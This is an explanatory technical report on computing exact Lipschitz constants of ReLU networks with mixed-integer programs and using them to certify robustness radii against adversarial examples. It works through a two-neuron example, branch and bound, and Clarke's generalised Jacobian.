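# Computing Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks under the l1 and l-infinity norms with mixed-integer programming

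## ReLU networks, Lipschitz constants and mixed-integer programs

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. If the constant is 3, moving the input by one unit moves the output by at most three. Researchers study the Lipschitz constants of neural networks largely because of adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. Researchers often measured a network's resistance to these examples by attacking it, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that such a measurement depends on how good the attack is. A Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on an attack, and it yields a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction.

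Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is hard in general. The structure of ReLU networks helps, because their graphs consist of flat pieces and the constant is the slope of the steepest piece. LipMIP, the method introduced in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020), formulates the search for that piece as a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which mature software exists.

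### Networks made of flat pieces

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed function to it, and in a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) that function is max(0, t): positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the last layer of neurons produces. With a single layer of neurons the whole computation is

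f(x) = c · ReLU(Wx + b),

where W holds the neurons' weights, b their biases and c the output weights. Deeper networks repeat the inner step.

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show nearly everything that matters about the method:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) − max(0, −x1 − x2 − 1),

with both inputs between −1 and 1, a square written [−1,1]². Neuron 1 has weights (1, 1), neuron 2 has weights (−1, −1), and both have bias −1. The output adds neuron 1 and subtracts neuron 2. Only the sum x1 + x2 matters to f. While the sum stays between −1 and 1 the output is zero, and beyond either limit the output follows the sum one for one.

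A neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern at an input is the list of these states. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) write it as a vector with one entry per neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, and the gradient, the vector of slopes in the input directions, is constant on each region. For a network with one layer of neurons, the gradient is Wᵀ Diag(a) c, where a is the pattern and Diag(a) removes the neurons that are off. In the example, the gradient is a1·(1, 1) + a2·(1, 1). Neuron 2 contributes a positive slope because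 the minus signs in its weights cancel the minus sign in front of it.

Two neurons have four conceivable patterns:

| Pattern (a1, a2) | Inputs with this pattern | f | Gradient | l1 norm of gradient | l-infinity norm of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | x1 + x2 > 1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | x1 + x2 < −1 | x1 + x2 + 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
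| (1, 1) | none | would be 2x1 + 2x2 | would be (2, 2) | would be 4 | would be 2 |

No input has the pattern (1, 1), because the pre-activations x1 + x2 − 1 and −x1 − x2 − 1 always add up to −2 and so cannot both be positive. Checking each neuron separately would not reveal this, since each pre-activation ranges from −3 to 1 over the square, so each neuron is on for some inputs.

Empty patterns are common. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) shows a network with two inputs and three neurons where seven of the eight patterns occur, and seven is the largest number of regions into which three lines can divide a plane. The number of regions can still grow quickly. The same survey describes a network with one input and L layers of four neurons each that has 4^L regions, so ten layers, or forty neurons, already give more than a million. Checking the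 regions one by one therefore works well for the example above but poorly for most other networks.

Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Some authors count every activation pattern, including patterns that occur only along a line or at a point. Others merge pieces on which the network computes the same function. One six-neuron network in their paper has between three and seven regions, depending on the definition. The running example has three under all six. The choice of definition mostly does not matter for Lipschitz constants, because merging pieces with the same function does not change the gradients, and only pieces with some area contribute a genuine gradient.

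### Measuring a change in the input

The size of a change to several numbers at once depends on the norm. For a vector v,

- the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, |v1| + … + |vd|;
- the l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of v1² + … + vd²;
- the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

The difference between the l1 and l-infinity norms is large when there are many inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. A change of l-infinity size 0.1 can shift every pixel by 0.1, which gives an l1 size of 78.4. In a change of l1 size 0.1, the sizes of the pixel shifts add up to 0.1, so if one pixel shifts by the full 0.1, the others cannot change.

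Given a norm, the Lipschitz constant of a network with one output over a set X of inputs is

L(f, X) = the supremum of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs x ≠ y in X.

The supremum is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. When X is the whole input space, this is the global constant. When X is smaller, such as a box around one image, it is the local constant, which is at most the global constant and may be much smaller. Splittgerber (2026) warns in *ExLipBaB* against confusing the local constant with local Lipschitz continuity. In analysis, a function is locally Lipschitz continuous if it has some finite constant near each point, but this property does not give the constant for a region chosen in advance.

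### Why the gradient takes the other norm

Inside one linear region the change in output is exactly g · v, where g is the gradient and v the change in input. Suppose the l-infinity norm measures v, so that no entry of v is larger than r in absolute value. Then

g · v ≤ |g1||v1| + … + |gd||vd| ≤ r (|g1| + … + |gd|).

The bracketed sum is the l1 norm of g. The bound is attained when each entry of v is r or −r, with the same sign as the corresponding slope. The absolute values of the slopes add up because all inputs can change at once.

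When the l1 norm of the input change is limited to r, the output changes most if the whole change is made in the coordinate with the largest |gi|. The output then changes by r times the l-infinity norm of g, which is the largest |gi|.

For any norm, the dual norm of g is the largest value of g · v over all v of norm at most 1. The l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other, and the l2 norm is its own dual. Hölder's inequality, in the form that Jordan and Dimakis use, bounds g · v above by the norm of v times the dual norm of g. This follows from applying the definition of the dual norm to v divided by its norm, then multiplying by the norm of v.

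A straight path between two inputs may cross several regions, but the inequality holds on each stretch with that region's gradient, so the overall ratio cannot exceed the largest dual norm on the path. A short step in the best direction within the steepest region attains that region's dual norm. The Lipschitz constant on a box is therefore the largest dual norm of the gradient over the regions that the box meets, setting aside the kinks between regions, where the gradient jumps.

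For the running example, the table gives an L-infinity constant of 2 and an L1 constant of 1 on [−1,1]². Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1. This move has l-infinity size 0.5 and l1 size 1, so the ratios are 2 and 1, which match the constants. Since the whole plane contains the same three regions, these are also the global constants.

If we overlooked the conflict between the neurons and admitted the pattern (1, 1), we would get 4 and 2. These are valid upper bounds, but they are twice the true values, so using them would halve any certified radius.

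On the smaller square [−0.4, 0.4]², the sum x1 + x2 stays between −0.8 and 0.8, so both neurons are off. The output and both Lipschitz constants are therefore zero on this square, which a global constant of 2 would not show.

These constants are easy to confuse because papers name them differently. Jordan and Dimakis name a constant after the norm on the input, so the number 2 in the example is an L-infinity constant. Weng and colleagues name it after the norm on the gradient, so in their notation the same 2 is L1. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) uses both conventions. Its subscripts refer to the input norm in the opening definitions and to the gradient norm in the description of sampling methods. From here on, this report follows Jordan and Dimakis, so the L-infinity constant corresponds to l-infinity changes to the input and the l1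 norm of the gradient. In other papers, it is safest to check which norm is in the denominator, whatever the constant is called.

### Mixed-integer programs

A linear program maximises a linear function of several variables under linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve even large ones quickly. A mixed-integer program, or MIP, also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, which for ReLU networks means 0 or 1. This makes the problem much harder in the worst case, because the number of possible combinations can double with each binary variable. The requirement also makes it possible to describe a ReLU network. Huchette and colleagues explain that the network is linear for every fixed choice of on and off neurons, so one binary variable per neuron can record whether it is on, and linear constraints can describe the rest of the network.

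For the example, the gradient is (a1 + a2, a1 + a2) and its l1 norm is 2a1 + 2a2. The L-infinity constant on the square is the answer to this program:

maximise 2a1 + 2a2
subject to 3a1 − 2 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 2 − 3a2,
with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and a1 and a2 each 0 or 1.

Setting a1 to 1 turns the left-hand inequality into x1 + x2 ≥ 1, the condition for neuron 1 to be on or exactly at its threshold. Setting a1 to 0 gives x1 + x2 ≥ −2, which holds everywhere in the square. The right-hand inequality works the same way for neuron 2. A general network also needs constraints that prevent an active neuron from being marked as off. They are unnecessary here because marking an active neuron as off can never increase the objective.

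### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is the standard way to solve a MIP. *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from the solver company Gurobi, and *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) both describe it for minimisation. For maximisation, the roles of the upper and lower bounds are swapped.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and lets a1 and a2 take any value from 0 to 1. The resulting linear program is called the LP relaxation. It still allows every solution of the MIP, so its maximum is at least the true maximum. In the example, the two inequalities together imply 3a1 + 3a2 ≤ 4, and the relaxation's maximum is 8/3, reached for instance at x = (0, 0) with a1 = a2 = 2/3. A neuron in a real network is either on or off, so these fractional values don't describe one, but 8/3 is still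 a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and is tighter than the bound of 4 obtained by treating the neurons separately.

Next the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, say a1, and branches, creating one subproblem with a1 = 0 and another with a1 = 1.

With a1 = 0, the relaxation reaches its maximum of 2 at a2 = 1. Both switches are integers, so this solution is feasible for the mixed-integer program. The constant is therefore at least 2, and this branch needs no further work. With a1 = 1, the sum x1 + x2 must be at least 1, which limits a2 to at most 1/3, and the relaxation's maximum is again 8/3. So far, the solver has proved that the constant lies between 2 and 8/3.

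The solver then splits the a1 = 1 branch on a2. Setting a2 = 1 gives the impossible pattern (1, 1) from the table, since x1 + x2 would have to be at least 1 and at most −1, so the solver discards that subproblem. Setting a2 = 0 gives a value of 2, which is no better than the best solution found so far, so the solver discards that branch too. No subproblems remain, so the lower and upper bounds are equal and the Lipschitz constant is 2.

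For two neurons, this takes more work than reading the table. The solver saves work when it can discard a subproblem early, because it then doesn't have to check each pattern beneath it. A network with 60 neurons has up to 2^60 patterns, about a billion billion, and a solver that has to check most of them will not finish in practice. Jordan and Dimakis accept exponential time as the worst case and rely on solvers usually doing much better.

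Solvers also tighten the relaxation as they run by adding inequalities, called cutting planes, that exclude fractional solutions but no feasible solutions of the mixed-integer program. Gurobi describes cutting planes as widely considered the largest single contributor to recent progress in the field. In the example, 3a1 + 3a2 ≤ 4 implies a1 + a2 ≤ 4/3, and therefore a1 + a2 ≤ 1, because a1 and a2 are whole numbers. Adding this last inequality lowers the relaxation's optimal value from 8/3 to 2 without any branching. The inequality means that the two neurons cannot both be on, and the solver can derive it by arithmetic without using the fact that the variables describe a network.

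The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is valid throughout the search, so a user can stop early and still use it. An upper bound is useful for a robustness guarantee because overestimating the constant only makes the certified radius smaller than it could be.

By Jordan and Dimakis's theorem, the program's true maximum equals the Lipschitz constant, but the value a solver returns is exact only up to the solver's tolerances. Solvers compute with rounded numbers, and Hoen and Gleixner report that commercial ones by default accept a relative gap of between 0.0001% and 0.01% between the two bounds. They also rechecked the decisions of SCIP, an academic solver, to discard parts of the search, and found all of them correct in the vast majority of cases. The errors occurred on numerically difficult problems and typically affected fewer than ten of the search's end points.

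LipMIP was the first method to compute l1 and l-infinity Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks exactly. Earlier techniques gave upper bounds, lower bounds or estimates with no guarantee. As of 2026, Splittgerber knew of only one other exact method for networks not specially constructed to have a known constant. That method, LipBaB (2021), applies branch and bound directly to regions of the input space and also handles the l2 norm. Splittgerber's ExLipBaB extends this approach from ReLU to other piecewise linear networks.

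## From a Lipschitz constant to a robustness guarantee

A network with a single output can sort inputs into two classes by the sign of that output. The margin, |f(x)|, is the amount the output has to change before the label can change.

Suppose the input moves from x to x + δ and the label changes. The outputs at the two points then have opposite signs, so they differ by at least |f(x)|. The Lipschitz constant L limits the same difference to L‖δ‖. Together,

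|f(x)| ≤ |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖,

so ‖δ‖ is at least |f(x)| / L. No input closer to x than the margin divided by the constant can have the other label, and this distance is the certified radius. Weng and colleagues draw the argument as a double cone. Two lines with slopes L and −L cross at the point (x, f(x)), the graph of f has to stay between them, and the radius is the distance at which the cone first touches zero.

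In the running example, the output at (1, 1) is 1, so the exact L-infinity constant of 2 certifies a radius of 0.5, and the exact L1 constant of 1 certifies a radius of 1. Neither radius can be increased, because the output reaches zero when x1 + x2 falls from 2 to 1. This happens if both inputs fall by 0.5, to (0.5, 0.5), or if one input falls by 1, to (1, 0). The looser upper bound of 4 on the L-infinity constant certifies a radius of only 0.25.

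At a distance of exactly 0.5 the output can be zero, which is a tie between the classes, so the guarantee covers only inputs strictly closer than the radius. The certificate is exact at (1, 1) because the shortest path to a zero output stays inside the steepest linear region. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that the bound is always exact for a linear classifier, which has only one region.

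A small constant alone does not ensure a large radius. Halving the output of the example network halves both its constant and its margin, so the radius at (1, 1) is still 0.5. The guarantee also covers only stability. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a model that is confidently wrong at x is certified to stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### More than two classes

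A classifier with more classes has one output per class, called a logit, and predicts the class whose logit is largest. For the prediction to change from class c to class j, the difference f_c − f_j has to fall to zero. This difference is itself a ReLU network with one output: it has the same neurons, and its output weights are those of class c minus those of class j. The two-class argument therefore applies to it unchanged. Writing L_j for the Lipschitz constant of f_c − f_j,

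certified radius = the smallest value of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j over all j ≠ c.

Hein and Andriushchenko proved a guarantee of this form for classifiers with continuous gradients, and Weng and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous.

The class with the second-largest logit doesn't always determine the radius. If its logit is 1 below the largest and the difference between the two logits has a Lipschitz constant of 1, it allows a radius of 1. A third class whose logit is 2 below the largest, but whose difference has a constant of 4, allows a radius of only 0.5.

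The number of class pairs grows from 45 with ten classes to almost half a million with a thousand. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) lists the computation needed for pairwise bounds among the limitations of its own training method. Computing one constant L for the whole list of logits, with inputs and outputs measured in the same norm, takes less computation. The radius is then the gap between the top two logits divided by the product of L and a factor, which Brau and colleagues give as 2 for the l-infinity norm, √2 for l2 and 1 for l1. The factor is 2 for l-infinity because the top logit can fall by the maximum output change while its rival rises by the same amount. Under l1, the fall and the rise together cannot exceed that maximum.

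The single constant can be much too pessimistic because it includes the effect of input changes that raise every logit equally. Such changes cannot alter the prediction, and they cancel out of the pairwise differences. Jordan and Dimakis avoid this problem with a norm on the outputs that covers all the differences in one program.

### Both points have to lie in the region

The inequality |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖ is guaranteed only if x and x + δ both belong to the set over which L was computed. This is always true for a global constant but may not be for a local one.

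A local Lipschitz constant bounds changes in the output only within the region where it was computed. If we add 0.5 to the output of the running example, the output at the origin becomes 0.5, and the local constant on the square [−0.4, 0.4]² is still 0. Dividing 0.5 by 0 would suggest that the label is certified at any distance, but the output at (−1, −1), outside the square, is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the label flips there.

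The remedy is to cap the radius. If the region contains every point within distance R of x, then

certified radius = the smaller of (margin / L) and R.

The square [−0.4, 0.4]² therefore certifies 0.4. Each choice of R gives a valid certificate, so Hein and Andriushchenko take the best one over all R. For the shifted network at the origin, with squares of different sizes, the l-infinity certificates are:

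| Square | L-infinity constant | Margin / constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.4, 0.4]² | 0 | no limit | 0.4 |
| [−0.5, 0.5]² | 0 | no limit | 0.5 |
| [−0.6, 0.6]² | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The certified radius grows with the square until the square reaches a sloping part of the graph, and then the radius drops by half. The largest certified radius is 0.5. The true distance to the nearest point where the output is zero is 0.75, because the output reaches zero where x1 + x2 = −1.5.

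Hein and Andriushchenko's proof explains the missing 0.25. They first bound the change in output by the average dual norm of the gradient along the straight path from x to x + δ, and then replace the average by the maximum over the region. On the path from the origin to (−0.75, −0.75), the gradient is zero for the first two-thirds and has l1 norm 2 for the last third. Its average norm is 2/3, and 0.5 divided by 2/3 is exactly 0.75. A Lipschitz constant keeps only the maximum, so the bound is the same as if the gradient had norm 2 along the whole path.

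A global constant can be a poor basis for certificates. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large areas, with sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions alone determine its global constant. In their experiments with the l2 norm, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than bounds from global constants. But the gain can be modest. Splittgerber computed exact l2 constants for a network with 11 inputs and two layers of 24 neurons. The constant was 4.23 globally, 4.12 when every input lay between −0.4 and 0.4, and 3.32 when they all lay between −0.1 and 0.1.

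The cap also matters for points near the edge of a region. The point (1, 1) is a corner of [−1, 1]², so R would be 0 there if the constants held only on the square. The radii of 0.5 and 1 are valid because the constants hold on the whole plane. If inputs must lie in the square, just as pixel values must lie in a fixed range, the region only has to contain the permitted inputs within distance R.

### Checking one input directly

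A mixed-integer program can also find the distance to the nearest adversarial example without a Lipschitz constant. Its constraints describe the network as before, but it minimises the distance between the altered input and the original. *FormuEvo* (2026), which uses language models to search for faster formulations, includes a version of this problem among its tests. That version minimises the l1 distance from the original image, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1 and requiring the logit of a chosen wrong class to be at least as large as the logit of the right one.

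Direct verification gives the true distance, so a certificate from a Lipschitz constant can match it but never exceed it. For the shifted network at the origin, direct verification gives 0.75 and the best Lipschitz certificate gives 0.5. The certified radius is a third smaller than the true distance even though the constants are exact, contrary to Luo and colleagues' statement that exact local constants yield "exact certified radii". When the guarantee fails, direct verification also returns an input that violates it. A Lipschitz certificate that falls short of the desired radius does not show whether an adversarial example exists within that radius.

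Direct verification now handles larger networks too. Early exact methods were slow. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites one that could take a few hours to check a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. The verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) was two to three orders of magnitude faster than the previous best and handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images, it found adversarial examples within an l-infinity distance of 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none.

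Direct verification is usually the better tool for a fixed list of inputs, but each new input requires solving a new mixed-integer program. A Lipschitz constant requires one hard computation per region, and then certifying any input in that region takes only a single run of the network to obtain the margin. In the running example, the global constant of 2 gives a certified l-infinity radius of |f(x)| / 2 at every point x of the plane. These certificates are useful when a system continually receives new inputs and must attach a guarantee to each answer, because solving a mixed-integer program every time would usually take too long.

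### Loose constants and the absolute value function

The best-known criticism of Lipschitz certificates comes from Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. They criticize the most common way of bounding the constant, which is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. Under the l-infinity norm, the constant of a layer with weight matrix W is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W. ReLU has a constant of 1, so it does not change the product.

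The function |x| shows the weakness. Its slope is −1 or 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1 in separate rows, so its constant is 1. The output layer adds the two neurons, so its constant is 2. The product of the layer constants is 2, twice the true value, because it allows for both neurons being active at once, when at most one is active for any input.

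Every ReLU network for |x| has a layerwise bound of at least 2, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. Huster and colleagues prove this by adding the total change in a function's slope along a line to the sizes of its slopes at the two far ends. This sum is at most 2k for a ReLU network with layerwise bound k, and it is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|. The function sin(x) also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope never stops changing, so no finite layerwise bound is enough to approximate it arbitrarily well over the whole line.

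Penalising the layerwise bound during training rules out functions the network could safely have used. Huster and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST in this way. The penalty first enlarged the certified radii, but raising it further reduced accuracy on unaltered images and eventually stopped improving the certificates, and adding layers helped little.

Their first proposition shows that Lipschitz certificates can work in principle. If examples of different classes always lie more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly with a certified radius of c/2. For 95% of MNIST images, the nearest image of another class is at least 0.98 away in the l-infinity norm, so a certified radius of 0.49 is possible for these images. The proposition only establishes that such a function exists. The one used in the proof measures distance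 to the nearest known examples and would probably do badly on new ones.

They also examined a tighter bound for networks with one hidden layer, which takes the worst activation pattern for the two weight matrices together. This bound gives the correct value of 1 for |x|. It is still too large when no input can produce the worst pattern, which is also why the running example gave 4 instead of 2.

To test how much of the absolute value problem comes from the networks and how much from the bound, Splittgerber trained ReLU networks on data from |x|, from 20 random starting points and with no restriction on their Lipschitz constants, then computed the exact constants with ExLipBaB. The mean true constant was 1.15 and the mean layerwise bound was 3.12. At a margin of 1, these means correspond to certified radii of about 0.87 and 0.32. The choice of norm does not matter here because the l1, l2 and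 l-infinity norms are the same for a single input. The networks had learned a function close to |x| with a constant close to 1, but the layerwise bound was too loose to show this. Splittgerber concludes that the impossibility result applies only to ReLU networks constrained layer by layer.

The reply is convincing within its limits, but it doesn't help with ReLU networks during training. Training needs a new bound at every step, and exact computation is far too slow for that. Splittgerber expects the layerwise product to remain common because it takes little computation.

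*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) had already tried to measure where certificates lose strength. It compared four distances for an ordinarily trained image classifier under the l2 norm: the radius from its layerwise upper bound, the radius from the global constant, the radius from the local constant, and the size of the smallest adversarial change that an attack could find. Each was larger than the one before, by factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. The certified radius from the layerwise bound was therefore about 82 times smaller than the adversarial change, and the looseness of that bound accounted for most of the gap. These factors are estimates, because the largest gradients found were used in place of the true constants, and undiscovered steeper gradients would make the 39.9 smaller. The last factor includes the loss from assuming the steepest slope along the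 entire path, which computing the constant more accurately cannot remove.

### Networks with a small constant by design

Most current work on Lipschitz certificates avoids measuring an existing network. Designers instead build each layer to have a constant of at most 1, so the product over all layers is also at most 1. They choose layers for which this product is close to the network's true constant. For the l2 norm, they usually use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Activations other than ReLU also help. The absolute value, for example, works well because its slope has size 1 on both sides of zero.

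Even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a network needs large margins to certify a large radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues obtain them by adding √2·c·L to the logit of every wrong class during training, where c is the radius they want to certify. The training loss is then low only when the right class's logit leads by enough to certify c. If c is too large, the best the network can do is give the same answer for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

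Researchers score such networks by certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen ε. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because attacks can miss adversarial examples, and *LiST* (2026) recommends using both to bracket the true value.

For years these networks did poorly on large image collections, and most had no more than 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They raised certified robust accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an l2 radius of 1. Their networks combine orthogonal matrices with an activation based on the absolute value, and the results kept improving as the networks grew. In *A Scalable Approach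 for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) constrain the global constant of the whole network during training and split the resulting large optimisation problem into smaller ones. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends certification to networks that label every pixel of an image.

An l2 certificate implies only a weak l-infinity one. In an image with 784 pixels, shifting every pixel by r changes the image by √784 · r = 28r in the l2 norm. An l2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only about 0.036. Someone who cares about small changes to every pixel at once needs a Lipschitz constant for the l-infinity norm.

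Lipschitz constants have uses beyond adversarial examples. Jordan and Dimakis mention certifying that a model treats similar individuals similarly. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, use networks with bounded L1 or L-infinity constants to model physical and social systems in which nearby trajectories never move apart.

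## The Lipschitz constant as the largest gradient norm

For a function with one output and a continuous gradient, the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient over the region. ReLU networks often meet neither condition. Classifiers usually have several outputs, and the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at its kinks, the inputs where some neuron's pre-activation is zero. The gradient is undefined at most of these inputs.

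Kinks normally take up no volume, so a randomly chosen input almost never lands on one. But an optimiser searches every permitted input for the largest value, so if a formula gives too large a value at a single point, the optimiser will return it. Jordan and Dimakis therefore extend the formula to cover kinks and work out when the chain rule evaluates it correctly.

### The generalised Jacobian

The Jacobian of a function is its matrix of partial derivatives, with one row for each output. For a single output, it is the gradient. At a kink, the Jacobian does not exist, and Clarke's generalised Jacobian replaces it with a set of matrices. At a point x, this set is the convex hull (all weighted averages) of the limits of Jacobians along sequences of differentiable points that approach x.

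The slopes of |x| near 0 are −1 and 1, so its generalised Jacobian at 0 is the interval [−1, 1]. In the running example, the line x1 + x2 = 1 separates a region with gradient (0, 0) from one with gradient (1, 1). On the line, the generalised Jacobian contains every vector (t, t) with t between 0 and 1. Where a ReLU network has an ordinary gradient, the generalised Jacobian contains only that gradient.

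Jordan and Dimakis's Theorem 1 covers any Lipschitz continuous function f on an open set X:

L(f, X) = the supremum of ‖G‖ over all G in the generalised Jacobians at points of X.

For a function with several outputs, ‖G‖ is the largest size of Gv over all input changes v of size at most 1. When there is only one output, ‖G‖ is the dual norm of G.

The proof uses Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz continuous function is differentiable except on a set of zero volume. A norm is convex, so its maximum over a convex hull occurs at a corner, and each corner is a limit of Jacobians at nearby differentiable points. The supremum, denoted M, is therefore the same with or without the non-differentiable points, a fact that *LipBaB* (2021) also uses.

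As before, a short step in the best direction shows that the Lipschitz constant is at least M. To show that it is at most M, Jordan and Dimakis write the change in output between x and y as an integral of slopes along the segment joining them. The whole segment might lie along a kink, where Rademacher's theorem gives no information, so they move to a nearby point where f is differentiable. Since f is continuous, the move barely changes the ratio of output change to step length, so slopes along a kink cannot exceed those at points where f is differentiable.

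The segment has to stay inside X, so X should be convex. Jordan and Dimakis's statement omits this condition. For example, max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) rises from 0 to 2 between x = −1 and x = 1 and is flat elsewhere. If X consists of the intervals (−3, −1) and (1, 3), every gradient on X is zero, but a point just below −1 and a point just above 1 give a ratio close to 1. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) includes convexity in its version of the bound. LipMIP is unaffected because it works on polytopes, which are convex.

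The requirement that X be open also matters in practice, because the formula can overestimate the constant on a closed set. The running example is zero everywhere on the closed square [−0.5, 0.5]², so its constant there is 0. But the corner (0.5, 0.5) lies on the line x1 + x2 = 1, where the generalised Jacobian contains (1, 1), the gradient of a region outside the square. Including that corner in the formula gives an L-infinity constant of 2. Jordan and Dimakis's guarantee for LipMIP therefore applies to an open neighbourhood of the polytope, which extends slightly beyond it on every side. The constant is 2 on every such neighbourhood of this square.

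### How the chain rule fails

Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule efficiently. Along each path through the network, it multiplies the weights by the slopes of the ReLUs. ReLU has no slope at zero, so the software has to assign it a value there. Jordan and Dimakis report that PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0.

They show the problem with the function

I(x) = 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

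This function equals x for every input, so its derivative and Lipschitz constant are both 1. At x = 0 the chain rule gives 2 − s − s, where s is the number picked for the slope of ReLU at zero. This is 2 when s = 0. Luo and colleagues write that PyTorch often uses s = 1, which would give 0. Maximising the computed derivative over all inputs with s = 0 would therefore give a Lipschitz constant of 2 instead of 1.

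A mixed-integer program allows even more freedom because it has a separate binary variable for each neuron, and a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero may count as either on or off. Jordan and Dimakis therefore study the set of all answers that the chain rule can give when each ReLU at its kink independently takes any slope from 0 to 1. For the identity at 0, this chain-rule set is the interval [0, 2].

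Such errors occur only on a set of zero volume. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that the chain rule gives a conservative mapping for ReLU networks, so it matches the true gradient at almost every input. Maximising over those inputs alone would be enough, but this requires strict inequalities, which optimisation solvers do not support.

The chain-rule set at a point can be larger than the generalised Jacobian, but it always contains the gradients of the regions that meet there, which include every corner of the generalised Jacobian. Tian and So (2025), in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, recall that Clarke's sum rule guarantees only that the generalised gradient of a sum lies within the sum of the generalised gradients. In one of their examples, |x| − |x| is zero everywhere, so its generalised gradient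 at 0 is {0}, but adding the sets for the two terms gives [−2, 2]. Because the chain-rule set contains every corner, the largest norm of its elements over a convex region is always an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant there.

Working directly with the generalised Jacobian would avoid the overestimate, but it is difficult. Tian and So prove that even deciding whether the generalised gradient of a piecewise affine function at a given point contains the zero vector is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

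### General position

Jordan and Dimakis instead identify networks for which the chain rule causes no overestimate. A network with d inputs is in general position if, for every group of k neurons, the set of inputs where all k pre-activations are zero is either empty or a finite union of flat pieces of dimension d − k. With two inputs, this means each kink consists of line segments, two kinks meet only at isolated points, and no three kinks meet at the same point. A deeper neuron's kink can bend where it crosses the kinks of earlier layers.

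The running example is in general position because its kinks, x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 + x2 = −1, are parallel lines. The formula for the identity is not in general position, because both of its kinks are at 0 and, with one input, general position requires that no two kinks coincide.

By Theorem 2, the chain-rule set of a network in general position equals the generalised Jacobian at every input. Jordan and Dimakis prove this by counting linear regions. When two kinks cross in the plane, four regions meet at the crossing, one for each on/off combination of the two neurons. In general, 2^k regions meet wherever k kinks do. They prove this count by adding the kinks one at a time, with the deepest neuron's last. The existing kinks intersect in a flat piece through the point. In general position, the new kink cuts across that piece rather than containing it, so it divides every region around the point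 in two.

Each combination of on and off at such a point is therefore the pattern of some region touching it, and the chain rule gives that region's gradient. This fails for the identity, where two kinks meet at 0 but only two regions do. The other two combinations give false slopes, 2 with both neurons on and 0 with both off.

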